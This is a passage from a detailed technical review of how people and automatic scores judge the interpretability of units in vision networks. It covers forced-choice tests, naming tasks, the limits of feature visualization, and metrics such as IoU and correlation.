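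The baseline is above 50 percent because both versions show the same photograph, and even without examples a person can guess that covering the dog matters more than covering the lawn. Zimmermann and colleagues formalised several such strategies, including choosing the version with the square nearer the edge or the one that leaves the main object visible. A drawing test has to rule out much the same strategies.

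The examples helped people little in the occlusion test, the forced-choice task that comes closest to testing whether they can tell where a filter responds. People may have recognised the theme of the reference images but not known which part of a photograph caused the response. However, the blurred photographs showed directly which patch was most important and helped no more than the other examples, which counts against this explanation. The task itself may also be hard, since a large square can hide several things at once and the filter's average over the whole map may depend on many parts of the image.

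### Nine networks and 130,000 answers

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the original task to test whether people better understand the units of larger and newer networks. They tested 767 units from seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. To choose each unit, the researchers picked a layer of the network at random and then a unit from that layer. Thirty people judged each unit.

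With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than the almost ten-year-old GoogLeNet, and the two newest designs scored lower. Most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven convolutional networks. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input than for an ordinary one, but photographs still worked better for both.

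The experiment could have missed a true difference of three or four points between networks. Scores in a pilot had a standard deviation of 15 points, so with 84 units per network, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each network's average and 2.3 points for the difference between two networks. Zimmermann and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of ten points, the size they considered practically relevant. Their results are good evidence that scale brings no large benefit, but they don't rule out a small benefit or loss.

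The researchers published the answers as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset. It contains more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those answers passed all the quality checks. The rest came from people who, for example, failed easy trials, finished too quickly or took part more than once.

Scores varied much more between the units of one network than between networks. Contrast in a unit's activation map correlated only weakly with accuracy, from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional networks, although Zimmermann and colleagues had expected people to find units with sharply peaked maps easier. This seems to conflict with the clicking experiment by Colin and colleagues, where models with more concentrated features scored much higher. The tasks might explain the difference, because a concentrated response makes it easier to find the right place to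 click, but a forced choice doesn't require finding a place. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared individual units, whereas Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six models.

### Extreme images and ordinary ones

The 80 percent accuracy comes from images at the very ends of each unit's range. The 2023 experiment used the strongest 180 images as references and took the query images from the next 20. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so these query images are among the top 0.02 percent.

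A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose a unit's activations follow a bell curve, and a person's impression of how well each image fits the references has a correlation of r with the true activation. If two images are d standard deviations apart, the chance that the person chooses correctly is:

P = Φ( r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The query images in the 2023 experiment would be about 7.2 standard deviations apart, so a correlation of only 0.16 is enough for 80 percent accuracy. The table shows how the same person would do on less extreme pairs.

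| Pair of query images | Distance in standard deviations | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 181st to 200th from each end | 7.2 | 80% |
| 99th and 1st percentile | 4.7 | 71% |
| 95th and 5th percentile | 3.3 | 65% |
| 85th and 15th percentile | 2.1 | 60% |
| Two random images | varies | 55% |

Real activations may not follow a bell curve, so the figures are only illustrative. But they show that someone can score 80 percent on extreme pairs and barely beat chance on ordinary ones.

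Zimmermann and colleagues measured this directly for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained on images with text. They kept the reference images the same and took the query images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply at the first step and kept falling as the images became less extreme. With synthetic references, it dropped to nearly 50 percent. The researchers concluded that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

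Units that were easy to judge from the most extreme images were not always easy with less extreme ones. This suggests that people sometimes recognise a pattern that fits only a unit's strongest responses, as with the neuron that responds to snow at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones. Some of the variation is probably noise, because with 30 answers per unit, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the change between two such scores has a larger one.

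The harder test would be unfair if the less extreme images belonged to a separate group with different content, which the references never showed. Zimmermann and colleagues reject this because the activations of the units they examined had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, the content could still change gradually along a smooth curve. La Rosa and colleagues found that the best description of a unit often changes between neighbouring ranges of activation within one distribution. Poor performance on the harder pairs could therefore come partly from showing people examples from only one end of the range. A fairer test would include references from the same range as the queries.

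### What synthetic images cannot guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) also addresses the gap between extreme and ordinary images, with a mathematical result about how well a person can use feature visualization to predict a unit's activation for a new image. The paper treats a unit as a function that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. Feature visualization gives the person the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values.

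A person who always predicts the midpoint between a filter's highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that if the person knows only that the function being visualized is a neural network, no method of using the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

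A unit with a single input, the brightness of a grey square, shows why. Its activation rises from 0 for black to 1 for white. One unit might stay near 0 until the square is almost white and then rise sharply, while another might rise sharply at first and then stay near 1. Feature visualization produces the same black and white squares for both units, but for a medium grey, one gives nearly 0 and the other nearly 1. Any prediction based on those squares alone will be wrong by at least about half the range for one of the units.

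A person who also knew that the activation rises in a straight line could work out that medium grey gives 0.5. But a photograph has many thousands of inputs, and with two or more, even knowing that the relationship is a straight line isn't enough, because the extreme images show whether each input raises or lowers the activation but not by how much.

These results concern what can be guaranteed, so they don't conflict with the 82 percent accuracy that people reached with synthetic images. Trained filters are not arbitrary functions, and their extremes evidently carry some information about how they respond to photographs. The argument also applies to the top-activating photographs, which are extremes too and, without further assumptions, leave the responses to other images just as undetermined.

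Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualizations were deliberately misleading. In one design, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows something else, such as a doughnut. An added classifier detects with 99.5 percent accuracy whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and switches the unit's response accordingly. Adding these circuits to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another design, all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

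Few people would manipulate a network in this way, but an ordinary GoogLeNet showed a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues compared how the network processed photographs of a class, such as cats, and the visualization of that class's output unit. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization's activations resembled those of cat photographs no more than photographs of unrelated classes did, and the similarity increased only in the last third. So a synthetic image can strongly activate the right output even though the network processes it differently from photographs in most layers. The test covered only output units, whose correct class is known, and filters in the middle of the network might behave differently. The researchers recommend using feature visualization to explore what a unit might respond to, and other methods to confirm it.

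### Choosing by elimination

A person can also pick the right query image without knowing what activates the filter. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating images suggest corn. Anyone who notices this can reject the query image that looks like corn and choose the other, even if the strongly activating images make no sense to them.

To measure how much this helps, they repeated the task for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images contain little or no information about what the unit responds to, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50 percent.

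| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy with uninformative references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

The results come from 62 people and 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, and from 46 people and 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32. Both scores were significantly above 50 percent. ResNet-50 had the higher original accuracy, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, so correcting for the baseline reverses their order. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw accuracies from this task cannot be compared between networks.

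That conclusion is sound, but the new order isn't secure. Subtracting the baseline is only one possible correction. Suppose people recognise the pattern in a share k of the trials and choose by elimination in the rest, where they are right with probability b. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × b, which gives:

k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50 this is 0.23/0.40 = 0.575, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264/0.464 = 0.569, so the networks are nearly tied by this measure. The original difference of three points was also close to the standard error of 2.3 points estimated above, and the baselines add more uncertainty. The available data are not enough to determine which of the two networks people understand better.

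Elimination doesn't account for all of the success on this task. When Borowski and colleagues showed people one strongly activating photograph and no weak ones, people couldn't use elimination but still chose correctly 73 percent of the time, so they must have recognised something in that photograph. Elimination may still explain why people did well on filters that the researchers themselves found incomprehensible.

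Knowing what suppresses a filter tells people something about it, and for the edge filter it would be half of a full description. But the score counts this knowledge as evidence that people understand what the filter encodes. Leaving out the weak references would remove the shortcut but lower accuracy. Colin and colleagues instead dropped the forced choice and had people click where a feature would appear.

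### A similarity model as the judge

Testing even a small network with people is expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. The IMI dataset was meant partly to help researchers develop an automatic replacement for human judges, and the first appeared in 2024. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel kept the same task but used DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of image similarity, to make the choices.

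Their machine interpretability score uses two query images, q⁺, which activates the filter strongly, and q⁻, which activates it weakly, along with two sets of reference images, E⁺ and E⁻. For each query q and set E, s(q, E) is the average similarity between q and the images in E.

1. Calculate how much better the strong query fits the strong references than the weak ones: Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻).
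2. Do the same for the weak query: Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).
3. Convert the difference Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ into a probability of choosing correctly, using an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 when the difference is zero.
4. Average the probabilities over 20 pairs of query images.

Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only the steepness of the curve to human answers, using 5 percent of the units in IMI. They report a value of 0.16 and write it as a multiplier of Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. But cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the score to 0.65. Since they report scores as high as 0.99, the 0.16 is presumably a divisor.

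Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ⁺ = 0.20 and Δ⁻ = −0.05, a difference of 0.25. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.56, which the curve converts to a probability of 0.83.

The score correlates well with people's results, at 0.98 for the averages of the networks in IMI and 0.80 for individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 for individual units. They then used the score to predict how people would do on units that nobody had tested. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and asked 236 people to judge them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in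 between.

This let Zimmermann and colleagues score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human judges. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, whereas the 2023 experiment had found no clear relationship for photographs. Most of the difference between networks came from their least understandable units. In some networks, a separate group of units scored only slightly above 0.5.

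The score also changed as the network trained. A ResNet-50 scored above 0.5 on average before training, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. A unit can therefore score above 0.5 without having learned any concept. The average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple patterns, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

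### What the automatic score inherits

The score uses the same extreme images as the human task, so a high value doesn't mean a unit is predictable on ordinary photographs. Less extreme query images would give a stricter score with little extra work. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the networks using the 98th and 2nd percentiles.

It also inherits the shortcut that Colin and colleagues found. Rearranging the formula makes this visible:

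Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures which query looks more like the strong references, and the second measures which looks more like the weak ones. In the example above, the brackets are 0.15 and 0.10, so the second, which reflects elimination, contributes two fifths of the total. If uninformative images replaced the strong references, the first bracket would be about zero, but the second would still give a score of 0.65.

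The close match with human results doesn't remove this problem, because people can use the same shortcut. A score based on elimination could closely match human results and still overstate how well people understand what activates a unit. The ranking of 835 networks might also change if elimination is easier in some networks than in others, as it was in ResNet-50 compared with ViT-B/32. Recalculating the scores without the second bracket would be an easy way to check.

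A better model of human similarity judgments is a less urgent improvement, because the existing score is already close to the limit set by noise in the human answers. Researchers would need to collect more answers per unit before they could show that a better model improved the score. DreamSim is no longer the best model available. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), it scored 50.5 percent on an odd-one-out image test, compared with 62.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, and 65.0 percent for the paper's own model.

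*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes a different task for similarity models, finding the odd one out. A unit scores well if its top-activating images look alike. Unlike the forced choice, this task does not depend on weakly activating reference images. But it measures only how similar the top images are, so the monarch unit in AlexNet would probably score very well even though it fails to respond to some monarchs.

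## Asking people to name what a filter responds to

In a naming task, people look at the images that activate a filter most and try to name something the images have in common. A forced choice doesn't require this, since people can pick the right image without being able to say why. Naming is quicker than predicting responses to new images, but it doesn't test whether the name is correct. If someone confidently gives a wrong name, the filter still counts as understandable.

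The usual steps are:

1. Show the filter's top-activating images, cropped or shaded so that the active regions stand out.
2. Ask for a common theme.
3. Ask which images do not fit it.
4. Divide the number of images that fit by the number shown.

Researchers often use "precision" to mean the share of image patches that fit the theme a person has named. If someone labels a set of 60 patches "lamp" and marks nine as misfits, the precision is 51/60, or 85 percent. This is more generous than ordinary precision, because it covers only the strongest responses and the same person chooses the theme and decides what fits.

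### Crowd workers and two networks

Zhou and colleagues followed these steps in 2014 and added a fifth, in which workers sorted each theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours through textures, surfaces and object parts to whole objects and scenes. Each set contained three extra images with strongly negative activations, and workers could not submit until they had marked these as misfits. This check stops careless clicking but is easy to pass, because images from the opposite end of the activation range are much easier to spot than a theme.

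The workers judged two networks with the same design, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet's object categories. Units with a clear theme were about equally common in every layer. Those in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while those in later layers responded more often to objects and scenes.

In the last pooled layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The same layer of the object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs.

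The number of units per object in the scene network had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, but only 0.54 with how common the object was in photographs. The workers couldn't know which objects were useful to the network, so this is decent evidence that they weren't just writing down whatever photographs usually contain.

### One filter, sixteen kinds of object

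In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, each question to annotators covered one filter from AlexNet's fifth layer and one kind of object. An annotator might see the ten cars that activated a filter most in one question and the ten cats that activated it most in another. The 256 filters and 16 kinds of object made 4,096 questions.

| Answer | Average share of filters per kind of object |
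|---|---|
| Part of the object, such as a wheel | 7% |
| Background, such as grass | 3% |
| Something else, such as a colour or texture | 10% |
| No common concept | 78% |

The figures don't support the paper's conclusion that most filters do not respond systematically to any concept. If wheels are clearly visible on only four of the 16 kinds of object, a perfect wheel filter would get "no common concept" for the other 12, and a layer made up entirely of such filters would score 75 percent in the last row. A better measure would be the number of filters that received no name for any kind of object.

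Another result in the paper supports this. The researchers set each filter's map to zero and measured how much the network's score for an object fell. An average of nine filters per kind of object had an unusually large effect. Annotators found no concept in only 18 percent of these filters. They found an object part in 40 percent, background in 4 percent and something else in 30 percent. A filter that matters for recognising cars probably responds strongly to something on cars, so its ten car images are more likely to have something in common.

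The two annotators' 79 percent agreement is also less impressive than it sounds. Two people answering at random in the proportions above would agree about 62 percent of the time, mostly on "no common concept". The annotators covered a little under half of the distance from there to perfect agreement. (This assumes that the objects they both judged had a typical mix of answers.)

Naming was an easier test to pass than detecting object parts across all the images. Annotators' names covered 59 of the 105 object parts marked in the dataset. Only 34 parts passed the detection test, which counted missed parts and false alarms, even though several filters could be combined to detect a part.

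### A hundred synthetic images

Gale and colleagues used a much stricter test. For each unit in three layers of AlexNet, participants saw a grid of 100 synthetic images and said whether they had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as a "no". Those who answered "yes" typed a simple name, such as "fish". Five or six people judged each grid.

| Layer | Units tested | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Names that match the top photograph |
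|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| First fully connected | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95% |

The last column covers only the units in the previous column. It compares the names people gave each unit with the category of the photograph that activated it most.

In the convolutional layer, 4.3 percent is 11 filters. If people had answered "yes" independently at the average rate, only about 1 percent of filters would have reached 80 percent, so people agreed about a few filters.

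The output layer works as a control. Each of its units learned to respond to one category and so has a correct name, but 41 percent still failed the test, so the test misses many units that have a name. If it missed the same share of object filters in the convolutional layer, the corrected figure would be about 7 percent, still far below the 55 percent (141 of 256) that the crowd workers found in the last pooled layer of the scene network.

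### Sorting pictures of birds

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, five annotators received 1,502 heatmaps on photographs of 12 bird species. They sorted the maps for each species into groups, named the groups, and left out any that made no sense to them. The heatmaps came from a small added network that condensed 4,096 units of a fully connected layer into five features per species, so the results are not about convolutional filters.

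For most species, annotators left between 20 and 40 percent of the maps unnamed. Usually, either all five annotators named a map or none did. Some unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear patch of background. Others were understandable, but too few maps were similar to form a group.

Annotators agreed more on how to group the maps than on what to name the groups. When each group could match at most one of another annotator's groups, 78 percent of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups. The names meant the same thing for only 57 percent of those maps. Multiplying the two figures suggests that two annotators grouped a map the same way and gave it a name with the same meaning about 44 percent of the time.

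The annotators did not know which maps came from the same feature, and they often put maps from different features in the same group. Only about half of a feature's named maps belonged to its most common group. In the usual naming task, people see the images for one feature together and give them a single name. Even the best such name would have fitted only about half of these maps.

### Why the shares differ

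| Study | What people judged | Images | Active regions | Standard for a name | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Units in several layers | 60 photographs | Cropped | Theme fits more than 75% | About 60% |
| *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* | Fifth-layer filters, by kind of object | 10 photographs | Shaded | Theme fits at least 7 of 10 | 20% |
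| Gale and colleagues | Last convolutional layer | 100 synthetic images | Not marked | 80% of people see an object | 4% |
| *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* | Single heatmaps | All maps for a species | Heatmap | Annotator puts it in a named group | 60–80% for most species |

The choice of layer cannot explain most of this variation. The first three studies all include the end of the convolutional layers in AlexNet-type networks, and their results range from 4 to 60 percent.

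The number of images doesn't explain the difference either. Suppose a theme truly fits 60 percent of a filter's strong images. By chance, it will fit at least seven out of ten about 38 percent of the time, but more than 45 out of 60 less than 1 percent of the time. Using ten images should therefore make the test easier to pass, yet the ten-image test produced the lower share. Splitting the question by kind of object probably had a much larger effect.

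The share of filters that pass depends considerably on how many people must see a theme. If each person has a 60 percent chance of seeing one, independently of the others, at least four out of five people will see one only 34 percent of the time. In practice the drop would be smaller, because people tend to find the same filters clear.

Highlighting the active regions also helps, though the size of the effect is uncertain even in the best direct test. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked 38 volunteers to rate sets of ten images from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. The sets represented 200 sparse-autoencoder features, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Some volunteers saw a feature's images with the relevant regions highlighted, and others saw them without highlighting. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer features by about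 half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for one feature that responded to upward-facing curves.

The half-point increase appears to come from features that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Only about four people rated each version of a set, so some of those low scores were probably due to chance, and a second group would have given higher ratings even without highlighting. A real effect is still plausible, because a small curve is easy to miss in a whole photograph, while an object such as a dog often fills most of it.

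### Themes that people supply themselves

Zhou and colleagues describe no way for people to answer that a set has no theme. Even when people can give that answer, they can find something to write down for most sets of photographs, especially if the photographs all show the same kind of object, such as cars. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a vision model to measure how similar randomly chosen regions of different images are, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.0005 for images from all of ImageNet and 0.40 for images from a single category.

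A simple control is to mix in sets of random regions from the same kinds of photographs and count how often people name a theme in them. If people name one for 30 percent of the random sets, naming one for 40 percent of a layer's filters is not very impressive.

It is hard to tell whether someone has named a real filter wrongly, because nobody knows the right answer. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, avoided this problem by assembling the image sets by hand. Thirty-three participants evaluated a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five image snippets that supposedly showed what the system had "seen". Participants labelled the snippets in a few words and rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done its job.

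| What the snippets had in common with the judged image | Rating | Labels with a relation to the tracks | Labels with an action | Labels with a surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the tracks and action | 62.8 | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| Relation only, with varied actions | 54.8 | 94% | 37% | 0% |
| Relation only, with the same wrong action in each | 56.6 | 96% | 35% | 1% |
| Action only, with varied relations | 39.9 | 87% | 37% | 0% |
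| A surface feature, such as red clothing | 31.9 | 12% | 31% | 42% |

In the fourth row, the intended theme was an action, such as walking. Only 37 percent of labels mentioned an action, while 87 percent mentioned a relation to the tracks, although that relation varied from snippet to snippet. A broad label such as "people near tracks" could still be true of all five snippets. In the last row, fewer than half of the labels mentioned the clothing or other detail that defined the set, and some people wrote only "person" or "man".

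The task probably encouraged this, because participants were thinking about danger, and the tracks mattered most to that. Naming filters carries a similar risk. Someone who knows that a network classifies birds will look for beaks and wings and may overlook that every highlighted beak is next to a patch of blue sky.

### "Dog", "fur" or "animal"

Suppose 36 of a filter's top 60 images show dogs, 12 show cats and 12 show carpets. The name "dog" then has 60 percent precision and fails the 75 percent standard, while "animal" passes with 80 percent. "Something furry" might fit all 60. The usual score therefore favors broad names, and a worker who prefers precise ones will make the same filter look less understandable. Taken far enough, this produces nearly meaningless names, such as "an object part", one of the vague answers in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

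Gale and colleagues give a real case in which the name may be too narrow. Using measurements instead of human judges, they examined units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. For every unit, more than 40 of the 100 images that activated it most showed something other than a bus. "Bus" would fail a 75 percent standard for all of these units, though "vehicle" might pass for some.

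A broad name can also hide differences between filters. For example, the name "lamp" fits all six lamp units in the scene network, even though each responded to a particular type of lamp.

Agreement is harder to measure when some people choose broader names than others. In the bird study, one annotator's "eye" corresponded to another's "head", "eye" and "head and wing". Counting two names as compatible when one covers part of the other raised agreement from 57 to 98 percent. This method is too generous because it also counts "wing" and "wing and eye" as compatible, even though people who used those names would predict different responses on a new photograph. The AlexNet annotators had similar trouble with dataset labels. Four labels for animal torsos passed the detection test but failed the naming test because people preferred more specific names such as "back" and "belly".

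*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) builds a penalty for broad names into an automatic naming system called MILAN. It scores a description d by

log P(d | regions) − λ log P(d)

where P(d | regions) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as d, P(d) is the probability that they would use d for any unit at all, and λ is 0.2. Suppose people would call a unit's regions "animal" with probability 0.30 and "dog face" with probability 0.20, and that they use these names for 5 percent and 0.5 percent of units in general. "Animal" scores −1.20 + 0.60 = −0.60, while "dog face" scores −1.61 + 1.06 = −0.55 and wins, although fewer people would have chosen it.

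Researchers could score the names people give to filters in the same way. This would correct for the habit of writing "animal" for everything, but a specific name that scores well could still be wrong.

### Patterns without a word

The instructions for the *FaCT* study included an example that clearly looked consistent but was hard to name. They also included a set of images that suggested "black" at first glance, although the highlighting covered only part of each black area. Without the highlighting, people would have had no reason to reject that name.

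Longer descriptions solve part of the problem. To train MILAN, its developers collected about 60,000 free-form descriptions from online workers, three for each of roughly 20,000 units in seven vision models. Workers saw 15 images per unit with the active regions marked. Phrases can describe patterns that a fixed list of words misses, such as the top edges of horizontal objects, or grass only when there are animals nearby. They can also list unrelated things that activate the same unit. One unit responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but the description MILAN generated left out the cupcakes.

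Other patterns may be impossible for people to describe. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, one filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. The researchers suggest that these may share some higher-order property that people are not aware of. All three are usually where the object touches the ground, so one possible name is "the point of contact with the ground", but the filter might instead be responding to several unrelated things.

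Sorting is a good alternative when words are the obstacle. People can put ten similar curves in one group without naming them, and researchers can measure how well different people's groups match. The bird study suggests that this is a fairer measure of what people share than comparing the names they give.

### Rating a name or a set of images

Many recent studies ask people to rate a description rather than write one. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), workers saw a unit's ten most activating images and rated from 1 to 5 whether a computer-written description fitted most of them. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which images to show or how to display them, and that these choices may affect the results.

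*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) used a similar scale for 200 randomly chosen units in each of five layers of two networks, with three raters per unit. On average, raters agreed with the automatic descriptions, most strongly in very early and very late layers. This fits the idea that colours and whole objects are easier to name than the features in between. But a low rating can mean either that a unit is hard to understand or that the program chose a bad description.

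Suggesting a name also makes the task easier. Someone who would never have thought of "chequered" may find it acceptable when they see it. Ratings of suggested names therefore aren't directly comparable with the share of units that people can name unaided.

Rating a set of images without any description, as in *FaCT*, avoids both problems. The volunteers rated the sparse-autoencoder features well above individual channels, the closest equivalent to filters in that study. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also built an automatic consistency score. It averages the similarity of the regions that activate a feature across pairs of images, giving more weight to strong activations, and subtracts the similarity of random regions. For late-layer features, the score's ranking correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 volunteers, and above 0.7 for 20 of them.

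That agreement shows that people give high ratings to sets of regions that look alike. But regions can share a concept without looking alike, so a filter for a more abstract concept could score lower on both measures. The railway ratings suggest how this might happen. Participants rated sets of snippets that showed different actions but always the same relation to the tracks below the precise sets, and about the same as sets with a single wrong action. Müller had expected people to welcome this variety, since it could mean the system had learned what makes a scene dangerous. Participants' comments on the variety were nearly always critical.

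The railway ratings measured how well the system did its job, including whether its decision was right, so they are only indirect evidence about filters. But people with the same preference when judging filters would rate one that responds to a single breed of dog in one pose above one that responds to dogs of every kind.

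## Checking a proposed name against the filter's activations on all images

A name can fit all of a filter's top-activating images and still be wrong, because those images give little evidence of whether the filter misses other examples of the concept.

Suppose a filter responds only to black dogs. The probe dataset has 10,000 images. Dogs appear in 500 of them, and 100 of those show black dogs. The filter's top 15 images all contain dogs, so raters accept the name "dog" without seeing the 400 images of other dogs, which don't activate the filter. They would also have to accept "animal". The table shows how four names score on all 10,000 images, treating the filter as either on or off.

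| Name | Images with the concept | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 500 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Animal | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Black labrador | 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 99.3% | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Precision and recall measure how well the filter detects the named concept, as in the monarch example. Of these scores, raters can estimate only precision from top images. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, was used earlier to score drawings, and here it compares images that activate the filter with images that don't.

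Most of a filter's effect comes from images that raters don't see. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes an experiment that set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for 0.26 percent of its total effect. That is almost nine times their share of the dataset, but even the top tenth of the images accounted for only 31 percent of the effect.

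### Two lists and a measure

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that most ways of checking a name have the same structure. They compare two lists with one entry per image:

- the activation vector a, where aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i (for a filter, usually the average of its map);
- the concept vector c, where cᵢ is 1 if image i shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, or the share of raters who say it does.

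A measure then turns the two lists into a single score, s(a, c). The paper fits 19 earlier evaluations into this framework. They differ in the measure, the source of the concept labels, the probe dataset, and whether each list entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a word. Network Dissection, for example, uses labelled pixels and IoU. The forced-choice task also fits, with the reference images replacing a written name and people's accuracy working roughly like AUC.

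The paper uses "precision" and "recall" the opposite way from the table above, because it treats the name as a prediction of the activations. Its statement that raters who judge top images measure "only recall" therefore means that they measure what fraction of the filter's strong responses show the concept.

### Adding and removing labels

A good measure should give the correct name a higher score than a name that is too narrow or too broad. The paper tests this with two sanity checks, both of which should lower the score. The missing labels test removes a random half of the concept's labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the concept's label to random images until twice as many images have it, which imitates a name that is too broad.

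The researchers ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1. A measure passed if this happened more than 90 percent of the time in both tests, for real and simulated units alike. These are the results for real units, with precision and recall as in the table above:

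| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | fails |
| Rank (Spearman) correlation | 64% | 49% | fails |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | passes |
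| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |

The F1-score, which has the same formula as Dice, also passes.

Precision and recall fail because each leaves out one kind of error. In the example, removing half of the "black dog" labels leaves 50 labelled images. The filter responds to all of them, so recall is still 1. With real units, removing random labels raises or lowers recall slightly by chance, which probably explains why it fell about half the time.

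Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a filter responds perfectly to a concept that appears in 10 of 10,000 images. Ten wrong extra labels lower the AUC from 1 to 0.9995, and five missing labels lower accuracy by the same amount. The thousands of images with neither the concept nor a response dominate both scores. Correlation falls to about 0.71 in either test, however rare the concept is, because it divides by the standard deviations, which are small for rare concepts. The right name still scores highest on accuracy and AUC, but by so little that a few labelling mistakes could reverse the order.

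The choice of images can also make a good measure fail. Ordinary correlation failed the extra labels test when half of the images came from the 0.2 percent that activated the unit most strongly and half were random, because the sample then had too few images that would show a name was too broad. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used a similar mix of five top-activating and five random images, so the correlations it reports may be too high for vague ideas such as "something with branches".

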